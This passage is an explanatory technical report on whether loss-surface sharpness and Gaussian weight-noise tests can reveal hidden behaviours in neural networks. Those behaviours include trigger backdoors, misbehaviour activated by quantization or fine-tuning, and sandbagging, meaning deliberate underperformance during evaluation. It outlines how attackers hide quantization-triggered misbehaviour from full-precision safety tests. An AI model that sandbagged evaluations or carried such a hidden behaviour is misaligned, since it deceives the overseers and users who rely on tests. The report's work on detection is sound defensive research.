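# Loss-surface sharpness and Gaussian weight noise as tests for hidden behaviour in neural networks

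## What is a hidden behaviour, and why might a network's weights reveal it?

In neural network security, a hidden behaviour is something a network does only under a condition that ordinary testing does not create. The condition may be a pattern in the input, a later change to the network's weights (its internal numbers), or the end of the test. A malicious developer may plant the behaviour, or careless training may produce it. Examiners who do not know the condition cannot test for it directly, so several research groups have looked for traces in the weights instead. Two measurements recur in this work. One is the sharpness of the loss surface, which is roughly how fast the network's errors grow when the weights shift a little. The other is how the network responds when random noise drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) is added to the weights.

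### Weights, loss and the loss surface

The internal numbers are the network's weights: millions of them in an image classifier, billions in a large language model. Training sets them. A loss function scores how far the network's output on each example lies from the right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to bring down the average score,

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i(w),$$

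where $w$ stands for all the weights together, $M$ is the number of examples and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The loss surface is this average regarded as a function of the weights, like a landscape in which every setting of the weights is a place and the loss is its height. Training walks downhill and stops somewhere low.

Sharpness is easy to see in a network with a single weight, where the loss landscape is a curve. Suppose one network has the loss $0.5(w-1)^2$ and another has $50(w-1)^2$. Both have zero loss at $w = 1$, but if the weight moves to 1.1, the first network's loss rises to 0.005 and the second's to 0.5, a hundred times as much. The first network is at a flat minimum and the second is at a sharp one. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) describes a flat minimum as one around which the function varies slowly over a relatively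 large neighbourhood, and a sharp minimum as one around which it rises rapidly within a small neighbourhood. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber) gives an older definition that is closer to the subject of this report. It defines a sharp minimum as one whose weights must be specified with high precision, while many of the weights at a flat minimum need only low precision.

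A real loss surface has as many directions as the network has weights, not just one, and it can be steep in some and flat in the rest. Keskar and colleagues estimated that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply in only about 5% of directions. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured success on benchmark tasks instead of the smooth training loss. Scores stayed level near the trained weights in nearly all random directions, and over a wider range in larger models, but dropped abruptly whenever the researchers searched for the worst direction. Random noise and a deliberately chosen change to the weights are therefore very different tests.

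A loss surface also depends on the dataset over which the loss is averaged. With the same weights, a classifier can be in a flat valley of the surface for ordinary photographs and on a steep slope of the surface for photographs with a white square in one corner.

### Rounding, retraining and success rates

People who run a language model on their own hardware often quantize it first, which means rounding its weights to a coarse grid of values to save memory. Each weight then typically takes 8 or 4 bits instead of 32 or 16. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes the common methods. The software splits the weights into blocks and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, so that every result lies between −1 and 1. It then rounds each result to the nearest entry in a fixed list. When the model runs, the software multiplies the rounded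 values by the same largest absolute value.

Suppose a block's largest weight is 0.8 and the list has five entries (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). A weight of 0.30 becomes 0.375 when divided by 0.8, rounds to 0.5, and comes back as 0.40 when multiplied by 0.8. Every other weight between 0.20 and 0.60 also comes back as 0.40. Real lists are longer and their intervals narrower, but a whole region of full-precision models still rounds to the same quantized model. The models in that region need not behave like each other or like the quantized model.

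Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but through further training. A user trains a released model on their own dataset, such as medical questions or computer code, to make it better at that kind of task.

Researchers measure how well a planted behaviour works by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the behaviour appears. In image classifiers, this is usually the percentage of test images with the attacker's mark that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. In a language model with a planted advertisement, it is the percentage of answers that contain the brand name. A hidden behaviour has a low rate before its condition holds and a high rate afterwards. Computing the rate requires knowing which behaviour to count, which is easy for the experimenter who planted it and much harder for anyone else.

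### What brings the behaviour out

The oldest kind of hidden behaviour is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) used a small white square in the bottom right corner of an image as the trigger. Without the square, a backdoored classifier labels pictures normally. A tester would have to find the trigger by chance, which is unlikely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that sampling a model's outputs cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs.

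Quantization-activated behaviour needs no special input. *ReQOR* (2026), a paper on defences, treats quantization as the activation condition for three possible behaviours: inserting attacker-chosen content into answers, refusing harmless requests, and complying with harmful requests that the full-precision model would refuse. The attacker first makes a model that misbehaves, then trains the misbehaviour out of the full-precision weights while keeping each weight inside its rounding interval, so that rounding brings the misbehaviour back. The released model passes its tests because, according to *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), security testing is done at full precision and the weights are rounded later, on the user's hardware. Egashira and colleagues add that an attacker can train the full-precision version to be unusually secure and advertise it on that basis.

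The user's own further training triggers fine-tuning-activated behaviour. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models whose hidden behaviour appears after fine-tuning on ordinary public datasets that contain no poisoned examples. A safety test of the released model examines weights that the user will never deploy. After fine-tuning, users may check only the task they trained for, so they could miss that a model now good at medical questions has also begun to recommend hamburgers.

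A hidden behaviour can depend on more than one of these conditions. Some of Hong and colleagues' classifiers have a working backdoor only after quantization, so the behaviour requires both the rounding and the white square.

Sandbagging is an unusual case because the hidden behaviour is competence. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines it as strategic underperformance during evaluation, where "strategic" means that the developer or the system itself caused it deliberately. Researchers usually study it through password-locked models, which they train to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The password lets the experimenter confirm that the model has the ability. A simpler way to produce sandbagging is to prompt a normal model to answer wrongly. This plants nothing in the weights, so results from prompted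 models may not carry over to trained ones.

Ordinary testing misses sandbagging because a low score from a model that is holding back looks just like a low score from a model that cannot do better. In a blinded exercise reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), examiners failed to detect a model trained to imitate a weaker one, either by reading transcripts or by prompting it to show its full ability.

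After quantization or fine-tuning, users can test the model again, as Gloaguen and colleagues recommend. This helps, but it leaves the work to the people least equipped to do it. Whoever vets a model before release cannot try every rounding format and dataset that users may later choose. A measurement on the released weights that didn't require knowing the hidden behaviour or the condition that triggers it would be very useful.

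### Two hypotheses

The sharpness hypothesis is that a model built to behave differently when its weights change should have a sharper loss surface than a clean model. Hong and colleagues stated it in an appendix. They expected attacks that alter a classifier's behaviour broadly to raise the Hessian trace, which is the curvature summed over all directions, because such a model has to be sensitive to the small weight changes that rounding causes. But they expected the trace to stay close to the clean model's when an attack alters predictions only locally, on one chosen image or on images with a trigger.

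If rounding a network's weights to 8 bits ruins its overall accuracy, the loss on ordinary data must rise a long way over a short distance, because rounding moves each weight very little. Sharpness measurements can still miss this rise. It may lie along one direction out of millions, so that a sum or average over all of them barely changes. Or the surface may be level at the released weights and rise only further out, beyond what local curvature measures. Chen and colleagues also report that every language model has a cliff in its worst direction. If so, finding a cliff is no evidence of tampering, and the hypothesis holds only if malicious models are sharper than clean ones by a usable margin. For a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary data unchanged, the hypothesis gives no clear reason to expect a difference on that data.

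The noise hypothesis is that random noise should disturb a planted behaviour, or its concealment, more than it disturbs general ability. Tice and colleagues proposed it for sandbagging. They argued that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best, but will sometimes raise a sandbagging model's score by breaking whatever causes the underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact. A rise in score is an attractive signal because it is an unusual result of random damage.

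Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if noise is likelier to disrupt the sandbagging than the skill that the benchmark measures, and that a harder benchmark may call on more delicate skills. Separate work by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to expect behaviours added late in training to be fragile. They describe a broad basin for basic language ability, which pre-training creates, and often narrower basins for the particular capabilities that later training adds. But in two of their three main models, the basin for safe behaviour was as wide as the one for basic ability, so behaviours added late are not always fragile, and an attacker might well be able to make a backdoor that withstands noise.

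### Three uses of noise

Experimenters add Gaussian noise to weights for three different purposes, and a success at one is easily mistaken for a success at another.

An examiner can expose a hidden behaviour by adding noise to a model's weights and checking for something that was absent before, such as a higher test score, an advertisement or a harmful answer. Tice and colleagues use noise this way. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest it as a substitute for fine-tuning that takes less compute, to trigger a dormant behaviour before a user does.

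Noise can also remove a behaviour. In the rounding example, the attacker needs the weight of 0.30 to stay between 0.20 and 0.60. If noise moves it to 0.19, it rounds to 0. If enough weights cross their boundaries, the quantized model is no longer the one the attacker prepared. Egashira and colleagues study Gaussian noise as a defence of this kind, which succeeds if no harmful behaviour appears after quantization. The defence can work without anyone learning whether a model was malicious, because users can apply it to every model they download. Taylor and colleagues also distinguish removal from detection in the case of sandbagging. Removal only has to leave no model underperforming, whereas detection also has to avoid flagging models that are not sandbagging.

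The remaining use of noise is to measure a model's fragility. The examiner adds more and more noise and records how quickly ordinary performance falls, whether or not any hidden behaviour appears. Fragility, like sharpness, is a property of the model, and it bears more on the sharpness hypothesis than on the noise hypothesis. A fragile model may be malicious, but it may also just be small or badly trained.

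### What an examiner has to work with

The tests an examiner can run depend on their access to the network. The usual levels are black-box (sending queries and reading answers), grey-box (seeing some of the internals) and white-box (seeing all weights and activations). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code and documentation. Definitions of grey-box access vary. Tice and colleagues use the term for permission to change the weights without seeing their values, which is all that a noise test requires. Sharpness measurements generally require more access, because they use a dataset and either the loss on it at many nearby settings of the weights or the derivatives of that loss.

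Someone who downloads an open model has its weights and can examine and alter them freely, but often lacks the training data. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators of proprietary models rarely if ever receive training data or model internals.

Neither kind of examiner has the trigger. Many experiments use the trigger, or a known list of malicious prompts, to measure whether a technique worked, which is legitimate as long as the technique itself did not depend on them. *ReQOR* states a strict version of this rule, in which the defender does not know whether the model is compromised, by which attack or towards which behaviour, and must fix every setting of the defence without observing attack success.

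A reference model, one known or assumed to be clean, is easy to take for granted. A sharpness of 900 is hard to interpret without knowing the sharpness of a clean network of the same design, trained on the same data. Researchers have that clean network because they made the malicious copy from it. An examiner may have only a rough substitute, as in Taylor and colleagues' exercise, where the examiners could compare each suspect with a weaker model they knew to be benign. Tice and colleagues argue that their test avoids this problem because a large rise in score under noise is suspicious even without a clean model for comparison. But Taylor and colleagues found smaller rises in the models they trained to sandbag, and some rise in the same models when the password was supplied, so a baseline is still needed.

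## How is the sharpness of a loss surface measured?

The two one-weight networks in the previous section had the losses $0.5(w-1)^2$ and $50(w-1)^2$. Their second derivatives, 1 and 100, measure how strongly each curve bends. A network with $p$ weights has a second derivative for every pair of weights, and these form a matrix with $p$ rows and $p$ columns, the Hessian:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

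When the weights move by a small amount $\delta$, the loss becomes approximately

$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the list of first derivatives. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the Hessian alone determines how fast the loss rises nearby.

Suppose a network has two weights and sits at a minimum with the Hessian

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

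Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.015, and moving the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.010. The steepest direction lies between the two. Moving the first weight by 0.085 and the second by 0.053, also a total distance of 0.1, raises the loss by 0.018. The curvature is 3.618 in that direction and 1.382 in the direction at right angles to it. These two curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For a network with $p$ weights, the Hessian has $p$ eigenvalues.

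A sharpness measure has to reduce these eigenvalues to one number. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, gives the curvature in the sharpest direction. The Hessian trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, here $3 + 2 = 5$. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, a software library for these calculations, recommend looking beyond the top eigenvalues because they may not represent the surface as a whole in a network with millions of weights.

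The trace has the opposite weakness. If a million directions each have a curvature of 0.01, their total is 10,000, and adding one direction with a curvature of 100 raises it by only 1%. Negative eigenvalues can also cancel positive ones. They appear when the model is not at a minimum for the data in use and the surface curves downwards in some directions. Eigenvalues of 100 and −95 have a trace of 5, the same as the gentle example above. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found extremely large negative eigenvalues in a 120-billion-parameter language model measured on a standard text dataset.

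### Working without the full matrix

The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. The usual methods need only the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector $v$, which software can compute without ever forming the matrix. It first calculates the gradient and then the single number $g^\top v$. Differentiating that number with respect to the weights gives

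$$\frac{\partial (g^\top v)}{\partial w} = Hv,$$

because $v$ does not depend on the weights. Yao and colleagues put the cost at about that of one backpropagation, the backward pass that computes an ordinary gradient. Another option is to calculate the gradient at two nearby points and divide the difference by the distance between them:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(w+\varepsilon v) - \nabla L(w-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

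Power iteration uses these products to find the largest eigenvalue. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the Hessian, rescaling it to length 1 each time, and the vector gradually turns towards the sharpest direction. In the example, starting from (1, 0), the curvature along the vector is 3.5 after one multiplication, 3.6 after two and 3.615 after three, close to the true value of 3.618. The method converges to the eigenvalue largest in absolute value, so on a model far from a minimum it may return a large negative one.

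Hutchinson's estimator finds the trace. It draws a vector $v$ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, computes $v^\top H v$, and averages the result over many draws. To see why this works, write out the product:

$$v^\top H v = \sum_i H_{ii}v_i^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} H_{ij}v_iv_j.$$

Every $v_i^2$ equals 1, so the first sum is exactly the trace. In the second sum each $v_iv_j$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the terms average to zero.

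For the example matrix, the vector (1, 1) gives $Hv = (4, 3)$ and $v^\top Hv = 7$. The vector (1, −1) gives $Hv = (2, -1)$ and $v^\top Hv = 3$. The mean is 5, which is the trace. The other two sign vectors, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), also give 7 and 3, so a single draw is always wrong by 2. A real network has too many sign vectors to try them all, so some error remains after any practical number of draws. As an example of current practice, *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) estimates the trace with random signs, divides it by the number of weights, and uses the same batches of data for every model.

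### The cost on a language model

Researchers disagree about whether these methods are practical for large language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, call direct measurement of the largest eigenvalue prohibitive because the fast attention software that language models rely on often cannot compute second derivatives, and the search for the eigenvalue can take hundreds of iterations and still fail to converge. They note that, as a result, most studies have used networks of around 10 million parameters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) likewise treats the full set of eigenvalues as infeasible to compute for billion-parameter models. It uses an estimate that takes less computation, and checks it against the true largest eigenvalue on a model with only 14 million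 parameters.

Granziol and Juarev avoided second derivatives by using the two-gradient formula. On a 32-billion-parameter model, one product took about 9 seconds for a batch of 64 text sequences on eight processors. At that speed, a trace estimate from 100 sign vectors would take about 16 minutes per batch. A laboratory could manage that, but most people who download a model to run at home could not. The estimate is unreliable if the step size $\varepsilon$ is so small that rounding error dominates, or so large that the formula averages out changes in curvature. In a 160-million-parameter model, a few eigenvalues stood out from the rest at steps of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, but not at $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-2}$, so an examiner who chose the step badly could miss the steep directions that matter.

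Kalra and colleagues propose a measure that takes less computation, called critical sharpness. They take the direction in which training would next move the weights and find the smallest step along it that raises the loss. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by the size of that step. Once the direction is known, the search needs only five or six forward passes, which are ordinary evaluations of the loss. But critical sharpness measures curvature only along that direction. For plain gradient descent, it is approximately a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and those whose eigenvectors are at right angles to the gradient get zero weight, so it would not detect a cliff planted in one of those directions.

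### Worst-case sharpness

The Hessian describes the surface only in the immediate neighbourhood of the weights, so it misses a rise that begins further out. Worst-case sharpness deals with this by fixing a radius $\rho$ and asking for the largest rise in loss within it:

$$S_{\max}(w) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \; L(w+\delta) - L(w).$$

At a minimum of the loss, this is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$ when the radius is small. In the two-weight example with $\rho = 0.1$, it equals 0.018, the rise along the steepest direction. The average rise under small random noise depends on the trace instead, as the next section explains. At larger radii, curvature at a point and sharpness over a finite distance can diverge. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the two can differ substantially in how well they explain a model's performance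 on new data.

To find the worst point, the software repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping them inside the radius. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) found that about 20 steps, requiring roughly 20 gradient calculations per batch, were typically enough. A common shortcut takes a single step of length $\rho$ along the gradient. Both methods can underestimate the true maximum but never overestimate it, so a model whose loss rises steeply in only a narrow region may look flatter than it is.

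The shape of the neighbourhood also matters, and a radius is meaningful only if the shape is specified. A ball limits the total distance that the weights move, while a box limits the change to each weight separately. Rounding is more like the box, since each weight moves only as far as its nearest grid value. The difference between the two shapes grows with the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, a box that lets each weight move by up to 0.001 has corners about 84 units from its centre.

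Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that if a model is not at a minimum, sharpness measured with a small radius $\rho$ hardly depends on curvature. The gradient is not zero, so the measured sharpness is about $\rho$ times the length of the gradient, which reflects how far the model is from having finished learning that dataset.

### The same function with a different sharpness

All three of these measures share a more basic problem, which a network with two weights is enough to show. Let the network multiply its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and let its loss be $(ab-1)^2$. Only the product $ab$ affects the output. At $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and at $(10, 0.1)$ the product is 1 and the loss is zero, so the two networks give identical answers to every input. When $ab = 1$, the Hessian is

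$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2b^2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's trace is $2 + 2 = 4$ at the first point and $0.02 + 200 = 200.02$ at the second. One eigenvalue is zero at both points, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace. The second point is sharper because $a$ is ten times larger there, so the same change in $b$ changes the product ten times as much. Adding 0.01 to $b$ raises the product from 1 to 1.01 at the first point and to 1.1 at the second, which gives losses of 0.0001 and 0.01.

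Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They studied networks of rectifiers, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a rectifier's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so scaling up one layer and scaling down the next to compensate leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. They proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large trace and largest eigenvalue. Rescaling can also inflate worst-case sharpness. If it shrinks one layer until the layer's total size is less than the search radius, the search can set the whole layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input.

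Language models contain the same structure. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) analyses their scale vectors (lists of numbers that multiply other weights one by one) and derives a Hessian of the same form as the one above.

If someone multiplies a whole layer by 10 before block-wise rounding, the largest weight in each block also grows tenfold, so the ratios that the software rounds stay the same and every weight gets the same entry as before. Rescaling can therefore raise the trace fifty-fold, as in the example, or lower it, without changing what the model does before or after quantization. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that rescaling can make a sharp minimum look flat.

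### Measuring changes in proportion to the weights

The standard reply is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight it affects. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, defined a magnitude-aware version of worst-case sharpness, which they call adaptive sharpness:

$$S_{\max}^{\mathrm{mag}}(w) = \max_{\|\delta/|w|\|\le\rho} \; L(w+\delta) - L(w),$$

where the division is weight by weight. A weight of 10 may now move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. Kwon and colleagues proved that the result does not change when a rescaling of the weights leaves the loss unchanged. The search costs about the same as before.

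The Hessian measures have magnitude-aware versions too, obtained by multiplying each entry $H_{ij}$ by $|w_i||w_j|$. At (1, 1) this changes nothing. At (10, 0.1) the entry 0.02 is multiplied by 100, the entry 200 by 0.01, and the two entries of 2 by 1. Both points now have the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a trace of 4, as two identical functions should.

This settles the objection for layer-by-layer rescaling, but sharpness still depends on the scale of the output. Doubling a classifier's final scores never changes which class comes top, but it does change the usual classification loss and hence the sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues handle this by dividing the scores by their spread before computing the loss.

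Attention layers, the parts of a language model that compare words with one another, are harder to correct for. They compute scores by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, and some ways of mixing the entries within each vector, such as rotating both vectors by the same angle, leave every score unchanged. Suppose the score is $q_1k_1 + q_2k_2$ and the loss is $(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2 - 2)^2$. Setting both vectors to (1, 1) gives a score of 2, and so does rotating both of them to $(\sqrt2, 0)$. The ordinary trace is 8 in both cases, but the magnitude-aware trace, $4(q_1^2k_1^2 + q_2^2k_2^2)$, rises from 8 to 16, so the correction introduces a difference between equivalent settings. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that existing measures fail on transformers, the design behind most language models, because of such symmetries. They propose geodesic sharpness, which treats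 all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point. They report that it tracks performance on new data better than earlier measures in both image and language transformers, although they have to approximate it in practice.

A measure that scales each change to the individual weight also matches rounding poorly. Rounding error depends on the largest weight in the block, so a tiny weight in the same block as a large one can change by 100% of its own value, which such a measure hardly allows. Kwon and colleagues also define a version that scales changes to the size of a whole group of weights, which seems closer to what quantization does.

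### Which data?

Sharpness can depend heavily on the choice of dataset. Kalra and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. Starting from the same weights each time, they moved in the direction of the update that further training would make and measured how far they could go before the loss rose on various datasets. When the training material was mostly mathematics, the sharpness for general web text was about ten times that for the other tasks. The amount of data seems to matter much less than the kind. Granziol and Juarev used 30 times as much text from the same source with a 160-million-parameter model and saw no meaningful change in the eigenvalues.

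If a model has a backdoor, an examiner without the trigger can measure sharpness only on clean inputs. Even a dataset with some triggered inputs might not help, because the loss, and therefore the Hessian trace, is an average over examples. If the trace is 100 on clean images and 1,000 on triggered ones, a dataset with 1% triggered images has a trace of 109. Tan and colleagues similarly point out that a surface can be sharp on part of the data and look flat on average, and they propose directional sharpness (described in a later section) partly in response. The measurement also depends on the labels. A backdoored network has a low loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels and may be near a minimum, but with the correct labels its loss is high and it is not at a minimum.

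Andriushchenko and colleagues tested sharpness on something close to hidden behaviour that nobody had planted. They used 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same task, varying only the random seed. All 50 did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but their error rates on one set of unusual questions ranged from 45% to 95%. Magnitude-aware sharpness had a rank correlation of no more than 0.04 with those error rates (1 would be a perfect match in ordering), so it was almost useless for telling the copies apart.

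### Ordinary training choices

Training can also make one clean model much sharper than another. The clearest influence is the learning rate $\eta$, which scales how far each training step moves the weights. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, a step of gradient descent turns $w$ into $(1-\eta\lambda)w$. When $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step leaves $w$ further from the minimum, so training cannot settle there. This limits the curvature to 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001.

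As Kalra and colleagues describe, sharpness under a constant learning rate usually rises during training until it is close to this limit of $2/\eta$, then hovers there. The limit takes a different form for Adam, the type of optimizer developers usually use to train language models, but sharpness still depends on the learning rate. In OLMo-2, sharpness fell early in training and then climbed steadily as the developers lowered the learning rate. Two checkpoints from the same honest training run can therefore differ in sharpness just because one is later than the other.

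Batch size, the number of examples behind each training step, has a similar effect. Keskar and colleagues' sharp minima came from training with large batches. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in some networks, weight decay all influence how noisy training is, so varying any of them may show the same trend. They also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on small images with varied settings. Magnitude-aware sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, and among the transformers many models with the same test error differed in sharpness by a factor of ten. None of these models had hidden behaviour, so a suspect model's sharpness would have to differ by more than a factor of ten to stand out, unless the examiner knew how the model was trained.

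### A fair comparison with a reference model

The reference model must have the same architecture as the suspect model. Yao and colleagues found that removing batch normalization, a standard layer that keeps a network's internal signals in a steady range, raised the Hessian trace of deeper image classifiers but lowered it in a 20-layer one. Because the effect changes direction with depth, no simple correction could account for it. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only models with the same architecture, on the same data points, because otherwise the loss surfaces are different.

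The examiner should also use the same labels, loss function and division into batches for both models. For worst-case sharpness, the radius, the shape of the neighbourhood and the number of search steps should be fixed. For Hessian measures, the numerical precision and step size should match, and using the same random sign vectors for both models prevents chance differences between draws from affecting the comparison. Because rescaling is nearly always possible, a magnitude-aware measure is usually the safer choice.

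Matching the training is harder. The optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and length of training should be the same. If an attacker made the suspect by training a public model further, that public model is a poor reference, because any extra training could have changed the suspect's sharpness. A copy of the public model given the same amount of extra training on harmless data would be a better reference. Several such copies are better still, because they show how much clean models vary. If their scores range from 600 to 1,100, a suspect's score of 900 is unremarkable. Someone who downloads a model with an unpublished training recipe can control every setting of the measurement but cannot build these copies, so they cannot tell whether an unusual value comes from tampering or from a low learning rate.

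## How is resilience to random weight noise measured?

A noise test needs no derivatives, so anyone who can run a downloaded model can do one, but it is slow because the model has to be run hundreds of times.

### The noise sweep

The examiner first chooses whether to measure the loss on a dataset, the accuracy on a benchmark, or the rate of a named behaviour such as mentioning a brand. Measuring this on the unaltered model gives a baseline. The examiner then picks a noise level σ, adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each weight, and repeats the measurement on the same questions. The original weights are restored after each draw so that noise does not build up, and the process is repeated with other random seeds and other values of σ. The results are plotted against σ, and a model is more resilient if its curve stays level up to a larger σ.

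Tice and colleagues raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, drawing new noise at each step. They ran the sweep with five seeds, which produced about 500 noisy copies of each model. They stopped at 0.01 because the models' output became incoherent beyond it.

The average score over draws describes how a model typically responds to noise. Tice and colleagues instead use the best score in their improvement ratio, which a later section covers, because they want to know whether any draw brings out a hidden ability. But the best of many draws will look good partly by chance. If scores vary between draws with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 500 will be about 9 points above the average. In *Neural Thickets*, a study of how often random noise improves language models, Gan and Isola (2026) guard against this by choosing the best noisy models on one set of questions and testing them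 on another.

### Choosing the scale of the noise

Tice and colleagues use the same σ for every weight, which is the simplest choice. Gloaguen and colleagues instead scale the noise so that its total length is the same in every layer. Suppose one layer has a million weights and another has 100 million. With σ = 0.001 in both, the noise has length 1 in the small layer and 10 in the large one. To give both layers noise of length 1, the examiner would have to lower σ to 0.0001 in the large layer.

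Other groups scale the noise on each weight to that weight's size, as in the magnitude-aware measures of the previous section, or to an outside standard. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scale the noise to the spread of the weights' random values before training. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) match the noise in each layer to the size of the error that rounding would cause there.

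Published noise levels are hard to compare, even when they use the same σ. For a network with $p$ weights, the noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{p}$. Gan and Isola used σ = 0.001 on models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, which moves the smallest model by about 22 units and the largest by about 179. The same σ can also be large for a model with small weights and negligible for one with large weights, so the rescaling objection to sharpness also applies to noise tests with a single σ.

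For their larger experiments, Tice and colleagues add noise through LoRA adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. This is faster but alters only the linear layers, and σ becomes the standard deviation of the entries in the thin matrices. By their conversion formula, an adapter σ of 0.1 corresponds to an ordinary σ of about 0.0035. Even when the standard deviations match, the adapter's changes to different weights are not independent, although Tice and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, adapters of the size they used turn 65,536 random numbers into changes to nearly 17 million weights.

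Measuring resilience to noise requires a reference model, just as measuring sharpness does. Springer and colleagues trained small language models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens (word fragments) and added the same noise to each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. None of these models had been tampered with, so an examiner who treated fragility as a sign of tampering would have been most suspicious of the ones trained longest.

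### Small noise measures the Hessian trace

When the recorded quantity is the loss and the noise is small, the result is one that the previous section has already described. Write $\varepsilon_i$ for the noise added to weight $i$. The approximation used there gives

$$L(w+\varepsilon) - L(w) \approx \sum_i g_i\varepsilon_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\varepsilon_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} H_{ij}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j.$$

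Now average over many draws. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the first sum averages to zero. The noise on different weights is independent, so the third does too. Each $\varepsilon_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w+\varepsilon) - L(w)\big] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Small Gaussian noise raises the loss by $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace on average. The argument is the same as for Hutchinson's estimator, with Gaussian numbers in place of random signs. The two-weight example in the previous section had a trace of 5, so noise with σ = 0.1 raises its loss by 0.025 on average. An examiner can calculate either the trace or the average rise from the other, so measuring both adds no information. Like the trace, the noise test can miss a single steep direction.

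*Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives the same formula and notes that the trace is almost always positive during training, which is why random noise usually raises the loss. If each weight has its own noise level $\sigma_i$, the average rise becomes a weighted trace, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 H_{ii}$. *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026) derives this step by step. Tests that scale the noise differently therefore measure different weighted sums of the same curvatures $H_{ii}$. Scaling the noise to the size of each weight gives the magnitude-aware trace.

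### Where the formula fails

The formula holds only for small σ. Chen and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a language model with 127 million weights and measured its loss on ordinary web text. The values in the last column below are calculated by assuming that the rise in loss is proportional to σ², with the scale set by the result at σ = 0.010.

| σ | Measured rise in loss | Rise predicted by the σ² rule |
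|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.72 |

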